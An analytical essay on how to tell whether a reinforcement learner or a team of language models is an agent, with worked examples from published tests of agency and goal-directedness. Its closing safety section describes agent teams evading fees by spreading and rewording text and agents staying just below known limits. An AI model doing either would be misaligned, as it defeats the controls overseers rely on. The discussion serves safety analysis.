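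The bias may also favour the ants. A colony has a nest and a queen and is small enough to hold in the hand, while a market has no particular place, so it is easier to imagine the colony as one creature. The difference is partly real, because workers keep the colony going and their success depends on its success, whereas traders can prosper by ruining one another. But a colony's ants sometimes split between two sites during a move, and they do better if they reunite. Until the move is over, it is hard to tell whether there are one or two colonies by looking for a boundary like an animal's, but if a colony is defined as the ants raising the same brood, there is one throughout.

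## A learning program made of an actor and a critic

Programmers specify the parts of a computer program, but it can still be unclear how many agents the program contains. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One common design has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each possible action will bring. After each attempt, the program corrects the critic by comparing its prediction with the actual reward, and adjusts the actor to favour the actions with the highest predicted reward.

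The actor and critic exchange very little information. The critic predicts a reward for each action, and the actor's score is just the prediction for the action it chose. The real reward corrects the critic and affects the actor only through the critic's later predictions.

Someone could call the whole program an agent, call each part an agent, or say that the program is only arithmetic and contains no agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes settling such questions by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to prices will probably change what it charges.

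### A mouse on ice

The simplest example has three squares in a row, with a mouse in the middle that can go left or right. The ice means that the mouse reaches its chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

The method starts with a choice of variables, here the mouse's decision, its final position, and whether it gets the cheese. The decision affects the position, and the position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism that determines how it depends on the ones before it. The mechanism is the mouse's policy for the decision, the slipperiness of the ice for the position, and the probability that the cheese is on the right for getting the cheese.

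The experimenter then changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the policy changes. The mouse needs a way to learn about each change, such as many repeated trials. At first, going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left gets it 30 per cent of the time. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these figures swap and the mouse learns to go left. The same happens if the ice carries the mouse the wrong way three times out of four. The experimenter therefore draws arrows from the cheese and ice mechanisms to the mouse's policy.

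In a further experiment, the experimenter hands out cheese by tossing a coin, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model that the experimenter could remove, so the method labels it the goal. The method labels the mouse's choice a decision because the policy responds to the cheese only while the choice makes a difference. The resulting graph contains one agent, which chooses a direction to get cheese.

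Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the right graph if, among other assumptions, every agent chooses the best policy available to it and the experimenter can set each mechanism at will. Those conditions are realistic for a small simulation, but nobody could set every mechanism in a whole market.

### What the actor and the critic are after

Kenton and colleagues discuss the actor and critic in general terms, but the two can also replace the mouse. After enough practice, the critic predicts 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right, and the actor goes right. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left and the actor still tries the left now and then, the predictions gradually swap and the actor starts going left.

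If the experimenter moves the cheese again but holds the critic's predictions at 0.3 and 0.7, the actor keeps going right, although it finds the cheese there only 30 per cent of the time. So the actor's policy depends on the cheese only through the critic, whose predictions respond directly to the cheese and the ice.

The method therefore finds two agents with different goals. Together they find the cheese, although neither has it as a goal. The actor's goal is a high prediction for the action it takes, *Y* = *Q*(*A*), where *Q* is the critic's list and *A* is the action. The critic's goal is accuracy, *W* = −(*R* − *Y*)², where *R* is the actual reward. If the critic predicts 0.7, it scores −0.09 when the program gets the cheese, worth 1, and −0.49 when the program gets nothing.

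If the experimenter leaves out the predictions and the two scores, keeping only the action, the position and the reward, the method instead finds a single agent whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate and say that the single-agent graph has less detail.

However, some graphs misrepresent the system. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had pointed to one that seems reasonable, in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is an ordinary mechanism. An analyst who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the program isn't trying to influence its position or its reward. The experiments show the mistake, because the actor's policy adapts when the critic's predictions change.

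This matters for safety because someone who checked the parts separately might find two harmless goals and miss what the pair does. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar problem with systems that recommend content. Designers had proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, to remove the incentive to push users towards more predictable opinions. But if engineers build that model from data on past users, it reflects how people change after seeing recommendations. The system's policy would then adapt to its own influence on people, which is what the designers wanted to prevent.

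The method also has a weakness that especially affects composite systems. If a person and a robot assistant have exactly the same goal, the method assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to fix in later work. The method might also identify two booking services as one agent if a builder scored them on their combined result, even if they never exchanged a message. So when the method finds a single agent, the parts may have a common goal without working closely together.

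### When training stops

If developers stop the trained program from learning and someone then moves the cheese, the actor still goes right, so it isn't an agent by the causal test. An ordinary thermostat fails the test for the same reason. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold.

Both can pass the test if the experimenter counts the process that created them. Designers who knew about the rewired heater would have built a different thermostat, and training in the new environment would have produced a different actor. Kenton and colleagues consider this an important insight, since much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that made it. Counting that process explains why the frozen actor heads for where the cheese used to be, but it also makes the test very easy to pass. A hammer would pass,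 because toolmakers would redesign it if nails changed, yet few people would call a hammer an agent, even together with its makers' plans. The wider test is more informative about training, which adjusts the program automatically, than about artefacts whose human designers do all the adapting.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns the causal definition into a matter of degree. Its criteria are the abilities to act towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relation changes. A thermostat does not meet all three, but a language model can adapt to what it reads in a conversation while its parameters stay the same. If someone tells the model that the cheese has moved, it may go left. An observer could call this a new policy or the same policy with a new input, and the causal test gives a different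 answer in each case.

### Nine moves out of ten

Tests based on prediction avoid this problem because they depend only on whether a goal predicts what the system does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network can play well by reacting to the board, without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while the description "it wants to win" is short and useful.

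Orseau and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a system. The device hypothesis describes it as following a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and the agent hypothesis describes it as pursuing a goal with occasional mistakes. An observer starts with some odds that the system is an agent rather than a device, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent divided by its probability if the system is a device.

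Suppose a system can move in four directions and makes nine of its ten moves towards a target. The agent hypothesis gives a move towards the target a probability of 0.85 and each of the other three moves 0.05. The device hypothesis gives all four moves 0.25. The likelihood ratio is

(0.85 / 0.25)⁹ × (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 12,000.

An observer who began with odds of only 1 to 99 that the system was an agent should now put them at about 120 to 1 in favour. (These figures assume a particular rate of mistakes. Orseau and colleagues average over all possible rates, which would reduce the ratio here to about 3,200.)

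But the calculation compares an agent only with a device that moves at random. If the target was always to the right, a device that goes right 85 per cent of the time would explain the same ten moves equally well, and the odds would stay at 1 to 99. The system might also have been heading for something beyond the target. Moving the target to the left, the kind of intervention Kenton and colleagues use, would help to separate these possibilities. Even with a good result, the observer would not know whether one component or several had produced the moves.

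Orseau and colleagues used better devices in their experiments. Their system moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react to what was in front of it and to its last move, which allowed 4²⁴ fixed rules. When the system ran in circles, the odds strongly favoured a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, they favoured an agent by almost 100,000 to 1. Despite the detours, the long and difficult trip gave more evidence of an agent.

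The result also depended on the set of hypotheses. When the system headed towards the magenta balloon and then turned off to the green one, the agent hypothesis was more probable only if it allowed the system to change its goal. When the system moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device, though neither hypothesis predicted its moves well. The method only compares the available explanations, so it can favour one even when both are poor.

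Kenton and colleagues object that this kind of test considers only a system's actual behaviour, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. The causal test has the opposite problem, because it may not count a frozen actor as an agent even though a goal may best explain the actor's behaviour as long as the cheese stays put. Someone who only needs to predict the actor's next move has little reason to care that it can no longer learn.

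### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also rely on prediction but give a score instead of choosing between two hypotheses. In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. They first find the policy that does equally well at getting cheese but is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its skill. The score is how much better this policy predicts the mouse than a coin toss would, measured in logarithms:

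0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the score measures how well the cheese explains the mouse's behaviour.

The score depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues calculated it for the best possible policies for reaching a goal area in a simulated world with a cliff and a gusty wind. The score was 37.8 when the area was one square and 18.9 when it was four squares. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

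MacDermott and colleagues' measure improves on Kenton's causal test because it doesn't need anyone to label certain variables as mechanisms. In Kenton's test, the same mouse can count as an agent with these labels and not without them. But the newer measure is worse at telling a goal from a means. For the mouse on the ice, it would score the final position at least as high as the cheese, since the mouse's choice can affect whether it gets the cheese only through its position. Kenton's experiment with the coin toss shows that the position is only a means.

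The score also depends on which variables someone measures. Any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the actions it produces, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would tell us little. If a system is pursuing a goal that involves variables nobody included, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goals.

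Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that such scores can't be objective because they show only how well a formal model fits the system. They point out that it is hard to tell whether a tennis player wants to win or to win by a certain margin. They also describe two mice racing for the same cheese. Each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes too large as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious practical problem for composite systems, but a quantity can be real and still be hard to calculate, as Rajcic and Søgaard recognize when they say that absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence.

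A system may also fail at a goal it is trying hard to reach because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A model that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower, but it can still get the top score for goal-directedness if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

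Looking inside a system can also help. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a small language model find its way through grids. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. These moves alone couldn't show whether the model had a second goal or had misunderstood the task. Arghal and colleagues also trained separate programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's actions broadly fitted this map. A move that looks aimless on the real grid may therefore make sense on the model's map, just as Pettit's kitchen robot might go to the wrong spot because it had misjudged where an object fell.

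### Four choices about a thermostat

If the number of agents in a program depends on which variables someone includes, it may seem that anything can be an agent if an observer wants it to be. Abel and colleagues argue that every attribution of agency depends on four prior choices, which together form a reference frame. They base these choices on the account by Barandiaran and colleagues and use a thermostat as their example.

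- The boundary. An observer can draw it around the thermostat in several ways, for example with or without the heater.
- The source of action. Whether the thermostat causes its own switching depends on which variables are in the causal model, as with the actor and critic.
- The goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal "set it to 20 degrees", so an observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
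- Adaptation. The thermostat gives different outputs at different temperatures, but always by the same rule. An observer has to decide whether this counts as adapting.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on a frame, the choice of which variables to model. They illustrate this with three reasonable models of the same thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its reading, the blueprint is the decision and accuracy is the goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out the accuracy instead, the goal becomes producing a certain kind of thermometer.

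Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that Abel's view makes agency a property of someone's perspective instead of the system. They want an objective requirement, and look for it in how a system processes information. Class I systems react to the present input and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states that carry information about the past, but transform their inputs by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done. If *I* is the input, *R* the response and *T* the rule, then leaving out random error,

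*Rₜ* = *Tₜ*(*Iₜ*) and *Tₜ*₊₁ = *G*(*Tₜ*, *Rₜ*),

where *G* determines how the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to this class isn't sufficient.

The requirement is useful because an engineer can test it on electronic circuits or living nerve cells, but it doesn't remove the need for a frame. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" commonly means on/off control in engineering. Memory may explain the difference. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has to retain, at 20 degrees, whether the heating is already on. The thermostat has a memory if the switch that holds this information is part of it, but if the switch belongs to the heater, the thermostat only receives the switch's position as another input.

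The actor raises the same question. During training, its rule changes in response to the results of its actions, so the actor, the critic and the training procedure together seem to belong to Class III. Someone who draws the boundary around the actor alone will say that something outside the actor keeps changing its rule.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, share the worry about observers but look for an answer in how living things maintain themselves. They argue that if a system counts as an agent whenever an observer calls one of its states preferred, the concept can't distinguish an organism's own norms from functions that a user assigns. A thermostat's function comes from its designer or user, while the parts of a cell help maintain the cell that keeps them working. This distinction is a good reason to prefer some frames when asking whose goal a system serves. It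 helps less in predicting the actor, which will move right whoever supplied its goal.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) points out that if an outside agent has to define the boundary between a system and its environment, that agent needs a boundary too, and so on without end. This regress would be fatal if drawing the boundary made something an agent. But an observer who draws a boundary around the actor only specifies which system she is asking about, and her choice doesn't affect whether the actor's policy changes when the cheese moves.

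Whether something counts as an agent can therefore depend on the frame without being arbitrary. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to her seat and 105 relative to the platform, and 60 would be wrong for either. In the same way, the program contains two agents in the detailed graph and one in the simpler graph, and the graph in which only the critic is an agent is a mistake. The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame and say it is unclear how to choose one.

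The purpose of the question often determines where to draw the boundary. Someone leaving the frozen program unattended in a building where people move the cheese should draw the boundary around the frozen program and expect it to keep going to the old place. But if the question is what its developers will release next year, the boundary should include the training, and we should expect a program that has learned where the cheese is now.

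## A team of language models

The actor and the critic exchange one number per action, while language models in a team can send each other any sentence, including plans and questions. The team's interfaces therefore constrain its members much less. In a common design, one model, called the orchestrator, directs several others, called workers.

### Orchestrators, workers and message standards

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a team of language models that the company put into its products in 2025. When a user asks a question, a lead model makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the system cuts off the lead's working text beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The lead then typically starts three to five worker models and tells each one what to find, which tools and sources to use, what form the answer should take, and where its task ends.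 The workers search at the same time and report back. If something is missing, the lead can start more workers. Finally, another model matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

On Anthropic's own research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 models led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent. The team did especially well on questions that split into many independent searches, such as naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. But such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many.

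This difference in token use makes it hard to say how much of the gain comes from teamwork. On another test, which involves finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. It accepts that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens. A single model using as many tokens might have closed part of the gap, though it would have had to fit everything into one working text. The workers also can't coordinate with each other or take new instructions while they search, so the team resembles a manager with several assistants more than a committee.

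All of these models come from one company, but message standards allow models from different companies to work together. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect AI systems to tools and data sources. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), a server lists its capabilities when a client requests them, and both sides must use only the capabilities they have declared. Agent2Agent, or A2A, connects agents to each other. Google created it, and the Linux Foundation (2025) launched it as an open project. After a year, the project had more than 150 organizations, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations lands in major cloud platforms*.

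The Agentic AI Foundation lists four things that A2A standardizes: a card that describes an agent's identity and abilities, a task with a record of its progress, a message, and an artifact (the task's output). A2A doesn't expose one agent's tools, memory, model or plans to another, so it applies Parnas's information hiding to whole agents instead of modules.

These protocols set the form of the messages in advance, but clients and servers can negotiate extensions to the Model Context Protocol, and an A2A message can carry ordinary text. Two agents can therefore bargain over a task or refuse it, as Hayek's traders can. They could also agree on contracts like those that Wentworth and Lorell describe, although neither could look inside the other to check whether it meant to honor them.

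### Whose goal is it?

Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that agents exchange information to achieve users' goals. The goal starts with the user, but her request has no further effect once she has sent it. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent's saved plan guides the later work. Suppose a user asks about a shortage of computer chips, and someone edits the plan to cover only chips for cars. The lead agent would presumably send its workers to read about car chips, although her request hadn't changed.

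The workers have narrower goals than the lead. In an early version of the system, the lead gave them instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's research on supply chains in 2025. Each worker did something reasonable with its instructions, but only the lead could detect what was missing from the whole answer, because it compared the results with the plan.

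The goal therefore belongs most naturally to the lead model and its plan, much as the goal of holding a party belonged to a single model with a memory file and a planning routine. The whole team may still count as an agent by Pettit's standard, because it tries other searches when one fails. But we would predict nearly the same behaviour if we described the lead as an agent and the workers as its tools.

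### Ten models and a hidden number

That description doesn't apply to a team without an orchestrator. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied such teams with a guessing game. Ten copies of a model each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the models learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Each sees its own earlier guesses but not the others', and doesn't know how many others there are.

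The game is hard because a good strategy for one player fails when everyone follows it. Suppose the target is 123 and all ten models keep halving the remaining range. They first guess 25 each, which totals 250 and is too high, then 12 each, which totals 120 and is too low. Their next guesses of 18, 15 and 13 are all too high. Every model now has evidence that 12 is too low and 13 is too high, and there is no whole number in between. The group can succeed if three models say 13 and seven say 12, but no model can tell from the feedback which number it should say. Groups of people can reliably solve the game by taking on different roles.

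Riedl tried three prompts. The first explained the game and recommended halving the range. The second also gave each model a persona, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who works on quantum computing and likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added instructions to think about what the others might guess, consider what roles they were playing, and adjust its own guess to complement theirs. He ran 200 groups with each prompt, using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

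### Information that only the combination carries

Riedl tested whether a group was more than ten separate guessers by measuring synergy, which is information that several parts give jointly and none gives alone. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a lamp lights up if they show different faces. Before the toss, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, an uncertainty of one bit. Seeing one coin leaves the chances at 50–50, so each coin alone gives 0 bits about the lamp. Seeing both reveals whether the lamp is on, so together they give 1 bit, all of it synergy.

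Most cases are mixed. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two sources give about an outcome into four parts:

joint information = redundancy + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergy.

Redundancy is the information that either source would give alone. Researchers can measure only three quantities, which are what each source gives separately and what the two give together, so they need a rule for redundancy before they can work out the rest. The choice of rule affects the result. If the lamp lights only when both coins show heads, each coin alone gives 0.31 bits and the two together give 0.81. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-coin amounts, which makes the synergy 0.5 bits. Another method measures synergy as how much someone could reveal about the lamp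 without revealing how either coin landed, which gives 0.31 bits.

Riedl checks some of his results with the common rule, which he calls conservative because it tends to overstate redundancy. Calling it conservative seems to be a mistake. Synergy equals the joint information, minus what each source gives alone, plus the redundancy, so a rule that overstates redundancy also overstates synergy.

His main measure avoids the need for such a rule. Let *V* be the group's error, meaning its total minus the target, and let *Xₖ* be how far agent *k*'s guess is from an equal share of the target. Writing *I*(*A*; *B*) for the information that *A* gives about *B*, the score at round *t* is

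*S* = *I*(*Vₜ*; *Vₜ*₊₁) − Σ *I*(*Xₖ*,*ₜ*; *Vₜ*₊₁),

where the sum runs over all the agents. The score is positive if the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. Riedl also computes the synergy between pairs of agents, by asking how well two agents' present guesses jointly predict their next guesses.

A negative main score is inconclusive. The score subtracts repeated information once for every agent, so it can be negative even when there is synergy. Suppose the group's error gives 0.5 bits of information about the next error, and all ten agents carry the same 0.1 bits. The group as a whole provides 0.4 bits that no single agent does, but the score is 0.5 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.5.

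Short games cause the opposite problem. If someone tosses two unrelated coins twice each, there is a one in four chance that both coins show both faces, and then either coin seems to predict the other perfectly. Estimates of information from a few rounds are too high for the same reason. To correct for this, Riedl compared each group with shuffled copies of its own record. In his main test, he cut the record into blocks of two rounds and shuffled the blocks, which keeps each agent's guesses under its own name but breaks up longer sequences. He then subtracted the typical score of the shuffled copies from the real score. In another test, he swapped the guesses among the agents within each round, which leaves every total unchanged but destroys any lasting difference between agents.

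### What the prompts changed

The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect.

| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main score above the shuffled copies? | yes (*p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | yes (*p* = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | yes (*p* = 0.02) |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
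| Do three agents together predict the group's next error? | no (*p* = 0.97) | no (*p* = 0.85) | yes (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

Groups with the plain prompt thus had synergy, but it had little to do with getting closer to the target. Personas made the agents differ from one another more consistently, so that some regularly guessed lower than others. With the last prompt they differed even more, and it also became possible to predict the whole group's performance from small sets of agents. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of models into an integrated group. But even with the last prompt, three agents predicted the group's error no better than the best pair among them, so the coordination did not depend on relationships among more than two agents.

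The evidence for synergy is weaker than it appears from the smallest *p*-values. Only 3.5 per cent of the groups had a main score that was significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. The finding therefore depends on pooling hundreds of groups, whose corrected scores had a median of only about 0.07 bits. The results for pairs also changed with the method. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed steady trends, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the groups that thought about the others didn't (*p* = 0.99). When his baseline was simulated players who simply halved the range, only the groups that thought about the others showed synergy (*p* = 0.025). A robust effect would have appeared with both methods, although Riedl reasonably regards the simulated baseline as the stricter test.

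The prompts also did not significantly change how often GPT-4.1 groups hit the target. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The next table gives their success rates, with the *p*-value for the main score in brackets.

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% (0.011) | 14% (0.233) | 5.5% (0.068) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% (0.002) | 59% (0.001) | 61% (0.006) |
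| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% (0.215) | 75% (0.00003) | 71% (0.000005) |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% (0.052) | 71% (0.010) | 58% (0.0002) |

Personas helped all four models, but also telling the agents to think about one another brought further improvement only for Llama 70B. The smallest model, Llama 8B, mostly swung between too high and too low. Its agents differed consistently from one another in at least 80 per cent of groups under every prompt, so having different members isn't enough. Riedl's analysis of the GPT-4.1 games suggests that a group also needs a common direction, because synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination (*p* = 0.014).

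Qwen3 failed in a different way. When its agents saw evidence that 8 was too low and 9 too high, they reread the instructions and repeated the same reasoning without giving an answer. Some considered that the others might have changed their guesses but couldn't work out what to do about it. Riedl got the games going again by telling the agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

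All five models are now old, but Riedl and Rosas still relied on these games in October 2026. More capable models might find complementary roles without being prompted to, or they might get stuck more often because they reason more about each other. The differences between Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen3 make it risky to guess which.

### Synergy without a goal

The lamp and its two coins have as much synergy as possible but no goal. Riedl likewise warns against reading the synergy in his own results as a sign of sophisticated thought, since much simpler systems also have it. Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This is a useful way to test claims that a system is "more than the sum of its parts", but it doesn't test whether the system is an agent.

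High synergy may even count against agency. If one of the two coins is missing, the other gives no information about the lamp. Riedl and Rosas note that synergy tends to be fragile for this reason, while redundancy is robust because several parts carry the same information. A team whose members were useless without each other would do badly on Pettit's test of internal robustness. A group would need some redundancy as well if it were to lose a member and still find the number.

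Synergy also doesn't identify the team as what might be an agent. Riedl and Rosas describe research that found synergy between the components of a single language model, mostly in its middle layers. Disabling the most synergistic components damaged the model's performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. So the same measure can give a positive result for one model, for ten models, or for a person working with a model. The researcher has to choose the parts, the outcome and the timescale. These are much like the choices that Abel and colleagues say every attribution of agency depends on.

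Riedl and Rosas also distinguish behaviour from mechanism. Even if the numbers are predictable only in combination, the agents may not affect each other in an equally complicated way, so researchers need to intervene to find out. A good test of agency would be to replace one of the ten agents halfway through a game, or to count one agent's guesses double, and see whether the rest adjusted until the total was right again. If they did, the group would have some of the robustness that Pettit requires. Its goal would still be unlike the company's decision to buy a safety guard that none of the owners wanted, because every agent's prompt already contains the goal of reaching the target, although no prompt specifies which agents should guess high and which low.

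### How roles can appear unassigned

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how such roles might develop. In the model, agents meet in pairs and each chooses to go or to defer, like two people at a narrow door. Each loses 1 if both go and gets 3 if both defer. If only one goes, that agent gets 6 and the other gets 2. When agents can't tell who should go, the stable outcome is for each to choose at random, which earns them 2.5 on average. Both would get more by always deferring, but then either could gain by going instead. If they always took opposite roles, they would average 4.

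Each agent has an identity, which is a fading record of its past choices. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy signal of whose record leans more towards going. The one that seems to lean more goes, the other defers, and both choices are added to their records. A small accidental difference can therefore grow into a lasting role. Whether it does depends on what Puelma Touzel calls the loop gain. For a single kind of encounter it is

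Λ = (2*β*/*γ*) × *η* × (1 − *ρ*)/*σ* × *u*.

Here *β* is how strongly choices affect the records, *γ* is how fast the records fade, *η* is how well agents interpret the signal, *σ* is the noise in it, and *u* is the strength of the convention that tells agents how to use it. The correlation *ρ* describes who meets whom. It is 0 if agents meet at random and close to −1 if a platform pairs the agents most inclined to go with those most inclined to defer. Differences disappear if Λ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

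Better coordination can thus produce a division of roles without any improvement in the agents. If Λ is 0.6 when agents meet at random, pairing opposites doubles it to 1.2, and roles appear. But if the agents interpret signals so badly that Λ starts at only 0.4, no matching rule can raise it above 0.8 or give them stable roles.

The model's game is designed to reward opposite choices, so the result doesn't show how often language models will behave this way. The result fits Riedl's finding that personas, which give agents something like a lasting identity, made them differ more consistently. However, Riedl's agents couldn't see one another's personas, so the feedback between them must have worked differently. The population in Puelma Touzel's model doesn't have a goal either. Each agent responds to its own payoffs, and the roles develop because the game rewards them.

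### General intelligence as a patchwork

Puelma Touzel connects this model to a hypothesis in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). Tomašev and colleagues suggest that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork of agents that together can do whatever people can do, although none of them is generally intelligent. They build on Drexler's services model but are most concerned about a patchwork that nobody planned.

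In their example, an orchestrator produces a financial analysis. One agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the revenue and income figures, and another runs code to find the trends. The orchestrator combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect many such combinations because businesses often prefer a cheap specialist to an expensive general model. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and A2A make it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills. The patchwork could grow gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It could also include people who do narrow jobs, as long as the AI agents set the objectives.

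The parts can combine in two ways. Some agents may form groups like firms, which act as one. List and Pettit argue that human organizations can have goals and beliefs that differ from those of their members, and the same may be true of these groups. Other agents may only interact through something like Hayek's market, where each follows its own incentives. Anthropic's research system is like a small firm. Many agents from different companies buying services from each other over A2A would be more like a market, though firms could form within it. A patchwork could therefore be generally intelligent without being an agent.

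No single test would reveal a patchwork, since there may be no particular moment when it arrives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest three signs to watch for.

- Networks of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general.
- New collaborations keep producing new kinds of ability, and the hardest task that any group can do gets harder.
- Some agents settle into stable groups that exchange a great deal of information, which might become the core of a larger intelligence.

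The first sign requires a broad range of tasks, because even the route service can do what none of its parts can. Comparing a network with the best single model on the same budget would also help, since a team may succeed mainly by spending more. The last sign is the most relevant to agency, because a stable group is more likely to keep pursuing a goal when some of its members change. But a busy stock exchange also has stable groups that exchange a lot of information, and few people would call it an agent.

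The claim that a patchwork may come first looks less secure now than when Tomašev and colleagues made it. Part of their evidence that individual models fell short was that most could not manage software tasks that would take a skilled person more than about three hours. That limit has risen rapidly since. If single models keep improving this fast, one may become general before any network does. Tomašev and colleagues think their proposals would still be needed in that case, because several such models would have to deal with each other.

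### What follows for safety

If a team is an agent, its developers need to know what the whole team is trying to do, which they can't learn by testing each member separately. They also need a way to stop it as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues point out that halting one agent isn't enough if it has already handed parts of its work to others, so someone has to keep track of those tasks wherever they are running. When no single member is fully responsible for a harm, the law could hold the team liable as one entity, as it does with companies.

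If the whole is more like a market, the agents have no common goal to correct, and safety depends on the rules for how they deal with each other. Tomašev and colleagues propose linking every agent to a legal owner, and automatically slowing or stopping trade when activity jumps. They also want agents to pay for the trouble they cause others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95 per cent repetition should pay a high fee, because it makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate.

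A system isn't safe just because it has no group agent. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market, without communicating or sharing a plan. But whether there is a group agent affects which remedies will last. A fee on repetitive text may be enough if each agent is only trying to keep its own costs down. If the agents form a team that wants the database full of its own material, the team could spread the text across many members and reword it until the fee no longer applied. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed limit they know about, so they recommend keeping some limits secret.

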